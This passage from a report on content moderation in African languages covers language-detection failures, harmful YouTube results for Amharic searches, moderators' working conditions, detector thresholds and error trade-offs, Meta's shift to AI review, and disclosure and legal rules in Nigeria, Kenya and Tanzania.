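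Meta told the Oversight Board that it does not have Igbo reviewers for routine moderation because demand is low. Igbo posts are supposed to go to reviewers who handle many languages with the help of machine translation. But if the software counts Igbo videos with English captions as English, Meta's estimate of demand will be too low.

The Board recommended better language detection and said that any post containing an unsupported language should go to the multilingual reviewers, even if it also contains a supported one. In *Homophobic Violence in West Africa* (2024), Meta agreed to do this only in part. It argued that reviewers who know the region often make better decisions than multilingual reviewers who know neither the region nor the language. It also said that reviewers can already send a post to another team. That option works only if a reviewer realises it is needed, and none of the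 three reviewers in this case appears to have used it.

Like the Kenyan slur decision, the case shows in unusual detail how one error happened, but it can't show how common such errors are. An outsider could get some idea by collecting posts with English captions and speech in Igbo, Hausa or Yoruba, reporting those that clearly break the rules, and comparing the outcomes with those for similar posts entirely in English.

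### Searching YouTube in Amharic

Weak moderation can also expose people to harmful material they never searched for. For *I Searched for a Religious Song in Amharic and Got Sexual Content*, Nigatu and Raji (2024) interviewed 15 Amharic-speaking women about YouTube. Several had come across sexual videos while looking for films, music or literature, including one who was about to pray and had searched for a religious song.

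Nigatu and Raji then ran harmless YouTube searches without logging in and collected the top 50 results for each, as they would appear in Ethiopia and four other countries. Amharic has its own script, Ge'ez, but people also type it in Latin letters. Of 31 searches in Latin letters, 19 returned at least two sexual videos that broke YouTube's rules. In Ge'ez, 17 of 31 returned at least one. The Ge'ez search that returned the most such videos, 12, was the name of a children's show.

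The study shows that an ordinary search could lead to such videos. Its figures don't measure how common they are on YouTube, because the researchers added search terms they had found as tags on sexual videos. They also ran no comparison in English, so the study can't show that Amharic speakers see more of this material than English speakers do.

Opening one of the videos often led to recommendations for more, including a migrant worker's recording of her employer sexually abusing her. Some channels presented sexual videos as medical advice, and one viewer responded by describing a real illness and asking for help. Many of the commenters who gave their location were in the Middle East, and some appeared to be domestic workers there, who may have little access to a doctor.

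At least 12 of the 15 women had reported harmful videos, but only two said YouTube had told them it had removed one. Others got no answer or stopped reporting after repeated failures. One woman kept separate accounts for religion, education and entertainment so that disturbing videos would not interrupt a sermon. The participants were all educated and aged 18 to 30, so children and older users may have different experiences.

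### Moderators and volunteers

Interviews can reveal rules and working conditions that no test of a platform's output would show. For the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation in Washington, Elswah interviewed 23 people about Swahili moderation in 2024, including 14 current or former moderators. The three companies in the study organise the work differently:

| Company | Rules | Who reviews what |
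|---|---|---|
| Meta | The same in every country | Swahili moderators also reviewed English posts from around the world |
| TikTok | Some vary by country | Mainly Kenyan moderators reviewed English and Swahili posts from across East Africa |
| JamiiForums | Applied according to each country's context | People from each country review its posts |

One former moderator of Meta's platforms recalled reviewing posts from Norway, the United States and Zimbabwe. TikTok's moderators had a narrower region to learn, but a reviewer who knows Kenya won't necessarily know how Tanzanians use a word such as *shoga*. JamiiForums, the Tanzanian discussion site, comes closest to matching posts with reviewers who have the relevant local knowledge. Its software removes only spam, insults and posts that users have reported repeatedly, and a moderator makes the final decision on the reported posts. A group of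 hostile users could probably still get a harmless post hidden for a while by reporting it repeatedly.

Time pressure makes unfamiliar language harder to handle. Moderators told Elswah that they reviewed hundreds of posts a day, and one had a daily target of 1,000. Meeting that target in an eight-hour shift would leave about 29 seconds for each post, including videos.

The interviews can't show how many decisions were wrong. Moderators had to keep their work secret, so those who agreed to talk may have had stronger complaints than their colleagues. Some of what they described may also be out of date, since Meta's main moderation contractor in Nairobi stopped working for it in January 2023.

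Elswah also surveyed 143 frequent social media users in Kenya and Tanzania. Of the 107 who had reported a post, about 46% said the platform acted on their report. The survey doesn't show how many of the reports were justified. Personal contacts sometimes worked better than the official process. A Tanzanian woman repeatedly reported a Swahili account impersonating a relative, with no result. A month later she emailed someone she knew at Meta, and the account was gone within two hours.

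In Ethiopia, volunteers do some of the work the platforms neglect. Chala interviewed 20 fact-checkers and people who reply to hate online. They also monitor posts and report abuse. One translates the platforms' rules into Amharic and Oromo and teaches people how to report a post. Most are unpaid, and they have none of the counselling or shift limits that an employer could provide. Some described lost sleep and fear of retaliation.

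Moderation can also hinder people who counter hate speech. A man who runs a fact-checking page on TikTok said that the system seems to react to sensitive words regardless of a post's purpose, and that appeals usually get a generic answer. Others avoid quoting the hate they are responding to. Their impressions are consistent with the classifiers' false alarms on counterspeech, though the platforms may use quite different software.

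Rival political groups use the same reporting tools to attack each other. Participants described successful posts suddenly attracting many reports, and said platforms don't distinguish these campaigns from honest complaints. The campaigns are a particular risk where moderators can't read a post's language and rely on the number of reports, as Bereket Tsegay did when he moderated TikTok videos in Kenya.

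### Which languages the tools support

Perspective API accepts Arabic and French, which are widely used in Africa, but not Swahili, Amharic or Oromo. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the tool, stopped accepting new requests for access after February 2026 and will shut it down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Existing users can run it until then, but Jigsaw won't help them move to another tool. Researchers who want to compare future detectors with Perspective will need to save its scores before the shutdown.

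The platforms disclose little about their moderation software. TikTok declined to say which African languages its automated moderation covers, Chamisa reports. It told Global Witness that its moderators speak Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu, but that describes its staff, not its classifiers. Meta has a slur list for Swahili markets but no routine human review in Igbo. Chala found that Meta, X and TikTok publish detailed rules and removal totals, but no error rates for Ethiopian languages. Google's 2023 report under European law counts YouTube moderators only by official EU language, so it doesn't show how many read Amharic or Swahili.

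Even an official list of supported languages would not show whether a tool works well in each one. Perspective API returns an error when it receives Amharic, which at least warns the user. A general language model such as gpt-oss-safeguard returns a label for text in almost any language, including ones it handles poorly. In the *ALTO* test, it returned a label for every Swahili text but missed more than half of the abuse.

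## Deciding whether and how to deploy a detector

The operator of a detector has to decide what happens once it labels a post. The software can remove the post, send it to a human reviewer, show it to fewer people or warn its author. The operator can also choose not to use the detector at all. An error rate that is acceptable for sending posts to review may be far too high for automatic removal, because a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in half a minute, whereas automatic removal takes down a post that wasn't abusive.

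### Two thresholds for one language

Suppose a platform carries 500,000 Hausa posts a day, of which 1,000 (0.2%) are hateful. At a lower threshold, its detector catches 60% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. At a higher threshold, it catches 30% and wrongly flags 0.05%. A reviewer checks 100 posts an hour. These numbers are hypothetical, but the results at the lower threshold are close to what Tonneau and colleagues found on Nigerian Twitter.

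| Per day | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts caught | 600 | 300 |
| Hateful posts missed | 400 | 700 |
| Other posts wrongly flagged | 4,990 | 250 |
| Precision | 11% | 55% |
| Reviewer hours | 56 | 5.5 |

If the platform automatically removed every post above the higher threshold, it would take down about 250 posts a day by mistake (91,000 a year) and still leave up most of the hate. Automatic removal at the lower threshold would be far worse, with nearly 5,000 wrongful removals a day.

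A platform can use the lower threshold with human review if it can pay for about seven reviewers a day. Lowering the threshold finds another 300 hateful posts but takes about 50 more hours of review. That is six hateful posts per hour, compared with about 55 per hour in the smaller queue at the higher threshold. A platform with only 20 reviewer hours a day could check the 550 highest-scoring posts first and then 1,450 of the rest. Choosing those 1,450 at random would find about 86 hateful posts, and working down from the highest scores would probably find more.

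Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter more when most of the queue is harmless. If each reviewer judges 90% of posts correctly, they remove 540 hateful posts and 499 others from the larger queue. The platform could require a second reviewer to confirm each removal. If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, this would reduce wrongful removals to about 50 and still remove 486 hateful posts. It would add only about ten hours of work, because the second reviewer would see only the 1,039 posts that the first wanted to remove. In practice, two people from the same city may misunderstand the same word, so the benefit would be smaller.

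### Choosing the action

No detector tested on random posts from Nigeria or Kenya has combined useful recall with the precision that automatic removal needs. Automatic removal is still reasonable for exact copies of a whole post that a reviewer who reads the language has already judged hateful. It should not extend to posts that merely contain the same text, because some people will be quoting it to object.

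Reducing a post's reach does less damage than removing it, especially if the limit ends once a reviewer has read the post. In the example, a temporary limit at the higher threshold would affect 250 harmless posts a day. A permanent limit at the lower threshold would affect thousands, and the people who posted them might never find out, so they couldn't appeal. Reduced reach also doesn't help a woman who receives a threat in a direct reply.

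A warning before posting leaves the decision with the author, so an operator can accept more false alarms. Warnings suit insults better than threats, since someone who wants to frighten another person can ignore them. Warnings could also discourage people from quoting abuse to criticise it. An operator should check how often people abandon harmless posts after seeing a warning.

The table gives a starting point for each of the four languages. The starting points are judgments based mainly on the AfriHate and *ALTO* results, and a test on a platform's own posts could change any of them.

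| Language | Hate speech and insults | Harassment of women |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | Trained classifier, with human review | Trial with human review for sexist statements; no use for threats or doxxing until someone has tested it |
| Swahili | Trained classifier, with reviewers from both Kenya and Tanzania | Trained model to sort tipline reports or replies to women candidates, with human review |
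| Nigerian Pidgin | Trained classifier for warnings about insults; a prompted model's second opinion on hate before human review | Do not deploy until tested |
| Yoruba | Trial of a prompted model, with human review | Do not deploy until tested |

Women still need a way to report harassment if no detector is deployed. Their reports should go straight to trained reviewers who read the language, and reviewers should check a threat against one person without waiting for many people to report it.

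A chatbot operator has fewer choices because the user is waiting for an answer. For Hausa, Yoruba and Swahili, a capable general model with a policy written in English is a sensible first candidate. A small local filter could replace it if cost is a problem and the filter passes a test on real messages. When the result is uncertain, the chatbot can ask what the user means before refusing. For Pidgin, an operator would first have to write its own test.

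### What to require before deployment

An operator should have the following for each language before a detector affects anybody's posts:

- Precision, recall and F1 for each class, since an average can hide a failure on hate, as it did in Yoruba.
- Results on a random sample of the platform's own recent posts. The operator can run the detector for a few weeks without acting on its labels, which also shows how long the review queue would be.
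- Separate figures for missed harm and over-flagging, with the number of posts behind each so that readers can judge how precise they are.
- A test on gendered harassment, with harmless posts about women as well as abuse. It should include messages that seem friendly out of context. A Tamil researcher told Shahid and colleagues that gig workers, who are usually men, would rate "you are my sweetheart" as harmless, while women who had received such comments recognised them as part of wider harassment.
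- A rule for posts in mixed or unidentified languages. Running both the Pidgin and the Yoruba detector on a mixed post should catch more abuse, but if each wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts, together they could flag up to 2%. If neither detector can handle a post, it should go to a person who can read it, and not to an English classifier by default.
- Native-speaking reviewers who know the country a post comes from. One company assigned Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects that they did not understand, according to a practitioner whom Shahid and colleagues interviewed.
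- An appeal to a different person, who reads the language and can question the rule or word list itself. The operator should publish how long appeals take and how many succeed in each language. The success rate isn't an error rate, because many people never appeal.

A small forum may not be able to run all these tests. It could follow the example of JamiiForums by leaving the hard decisions to people and using software only for narrow tasks such as removing spam.

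### Meta's move to automated review

Meta, by contrast, announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside moderation companies. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the replacement tools use large language models. In June, Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reported that AI already did half of Meta's content review. Meta planned for AI to take over more than 90% of review for certain content formats by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

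Meta (2026) announced in March that its new systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. Because the 98% is a share of people, someone in Lagos who speaks English, Pidgin and Yoruba could be counted even if the systems handled only English. The announcement does not list the languages or give results for any of them.

The results Meta gives are mostly about fraud and sexual solicitation. Its systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Reports of fake accounts for the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. These gains are useful, but software can often detect a scam from a copied logo, a strange web address or a sudden change of password. Deciding whether *aboki* is an insult requires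 understanding the sentence and knowing something about the writer and reader.

In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to compare each system with its most experienced reviewers and deploy it only if it consistently does better than current methods. The rule is sensible, but its value depends on the language. Meta told the Oversight Board in the Igbo video case that it had no Igbo reviewers for routine moderation, so it is unclear whose decisions an Igbo system would be compared with. A system could also easily beat the current method in a language where that method is machine translation.

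Meta employees have since told the Guardian that the AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and removes posts it shouldn't. They also said that some of the remaining teams had only half to two-thirds of their former staff, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations.

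Both accounts could be true. Suppose 5% of the human reviewers' mistakes were in languages such as Hausa and Yoruba. If AI made 25% more mistakes than people in those languages and 15% fewer in all the others, the total would still be 13% lower. These figures are invented. Meta could settle the question by publishing its error rates for each language.

### How far to automate

Much of the case for automation is that there are too many posts for people to read. Checking even 1% of Nigerian tweets would mean thousands of reviews a day. Industry practitioners also told Shahid and colleagues that AI spares people tedious and distressing work. Automation is most attractive where the alternative is no competent review, because a model that classifies Igbo posts imperfectly may still do better than a reviewer who doesn't understand Igbo.

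Strong general models are also narrowing the gap between languages. On AfriGuard, GPT-5.6 Luna's safety score was only two points lower in African languages than in English. But that test measured how a chatbot answers requests, and nobody appears to have published a similar result for how well current models detect hateful posts in the four languages.

Muhammad and colleagues say that models built on AfriHate should not remove posts automatically. They are also concerned about who gets protected, because moderation has often focused on high-profile people and overlooked large hate campaigns against minorities. An automated system could repeat this pattern if it checked popular posts first.

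Critics of Meta's plan expect users in poorer countries to suffer most. APC, a digital rights network, notes in *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that the 8,000 job cuts Meta announced in May 2026 included staff who worked on platform safety. It points to X, where the use of slurs for gay men rose by 58% under Elon Musk. However, X also restored suspended accounts and changed its approach to moderation in that period, so the rise can't be attributed to staff cuts alone.

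On the present evidence, using automation to sort posts is justified in all four languages, as long as people who read the language make the final decision on removals. Cutting these reviewers to save money would also make the software harder to check, because it is tested against their labels.

### Why companies leave gaps

Shahid and colleagues argue that data is scarce partly because of company decisions. A specialist who had worked at Meta told them that its safety team put the United States first because most of the revenue came from Western markets. The specialist also recalled that a social media company had only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring. Shahid and colleagues also cite a 2021 report that Meta spent 87% of its global misinformation budget on the United States, which had about 10% of its users.

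Local alternatives are also short of money and other resources. Startups and small moderation vendors said large companies often wanted their tools and datasets, but only for free. Swahili researchers could not buy the necessary processors in Kenya or Tanzania and relied on contacts in the United States for access. Academic teams often had undergraduates label abuse, with no mental health support to offer them.

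The interviews are credible evidence of how some specialists see the problem, but 22 interviews can't show how much of the error rate comes from underinvestment. Only four participants worked on safety at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok, and half were based at Western institutions. Some difficulties would remain even with a generous budget. Most multilingual models split words into fragments based on how often the fragments occur, which can break a long Swahili word in the wrong places. A linguist working on Quechua, which also builds long words from many parts, said that splitting words by their grammar significantly improved results. Paying for more labels might not help much in Pidgin.

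The detector is often the cheapest part of the system, so operators have an incentive to pay for it without also paying for reviewers. An operator without Hausa reviewers, for example, will have to let the software remove posts by itself or ignore what it flags.

### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report on their moderators twice a year. They must give the number of people who moderate in each official EU language, the moderators' qualifications and linguistic expertise, and the accuracy of their automated moderation in each of those languages. The Act does not set a minimum number of moderators for any language.

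None of this applies to Hausa, Yoruba, Swahili or Pidgin, because none is an official EU language. A platform can comply without disclosing whether anybody on its staff reads Hausa. The format would still be a useful model for Nigerian or Kenyan regulators, who could ask for the same figures for their own countries' languages. The Act also requires that people, and not software alone, decide users' complaints about moderation. Meta promises a human decision on appeals over disabled accounts, but its March documents contain no similar promise for appeals over the removal of a single post.

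African rules on online abuse are less developed. The African Union adopted a convention on violence against women in February 2025, but ARTICLE 19 (2026) criticises it for giving no practical guidance on online attacks. The African Union's human rights commission, the ACHPR, had already ordered a continental study of digital violence against women, citing a lack of adequate information.

The commission published the draft on 3 November 2026 and took written comments until 4 December. According to AIthropology Lab's *The violence left out of the record* (2026), the draft covers 20 countries, including Nigeria, Kenya and Tanzania, and finds that none has a specific, comprehensive law on digital violence against women. Survivors have to use laws on cybercrime, defamation or public morality instead.

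Some of those laws can be used against the survivor. In Kenya, Tanzania and three other countries, obscenity or public decency rules can apply to a woman whose intimate image someone else shared without her consent, even if that person made the image with AI. An operator should therefore be very careful about sending flagged material to the police automatically, because it could become evidence in a case against the survivor.

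The draft also finds that official data are poor. Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania do not break down cybercrime statistics by the victim's sex, and none of the four East African countries in the study has a national database of gender-based violence that includes digital abuse. The draft estimates that about one in three women surveyed or interviewed had experienced digital violence, but this estimate is also weak because it combines studies with different samples and questions.

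Kenya's 2025–26 health survey has since provided better figures, finding that 26% of women aged 15 to 49 had experienced technology-facilitated violence at least once, often from a husband or partner. An operator still can't work out from this what share of posts are abusive, which it needs to know to predict precision. Abuse from a partner is also likely to arrive in private messages, which a detector for public posts wouldn't cover.

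### What a test in English can cover

A company that has tested its system mainly in English can make justified claims about how well it works in English. The test can also reveal faults that affect every language, such as a badly written rule or a broken appeal form. It may also provide some evidence of how well the system detects harms that software recognises from images or account activity, although scammers in Nairobi may behave differently from those in New York.

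A detector's English score doesn't show how much abuse it misses in Hausa or how many harmless Yoruba posts it flags. Scores are more often lower in these languages than in English, but the English score isn't a reliable upper limit, since Udeze and Voigt's classifier detected hate better in Pidgin than in English.

A detector's score on English posts doesn't show how well it will work on posts translated into English, because translation can lose the abuse. For example, a detector might catch 80% of abusive posts in an English test. If translation preserves the abuse in 70% of abusive Swahili posts, and the detector catches 80% of those and none of the rest, it will catch only 56% overall.

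A company could state the limits in one sentence, for example: "We tested this filter in English and Swahili, and have no results for Hausa, Yoruba or Pidgin." A Nigerian school or newspaper that read this would know it has to run its own test before using the filter.
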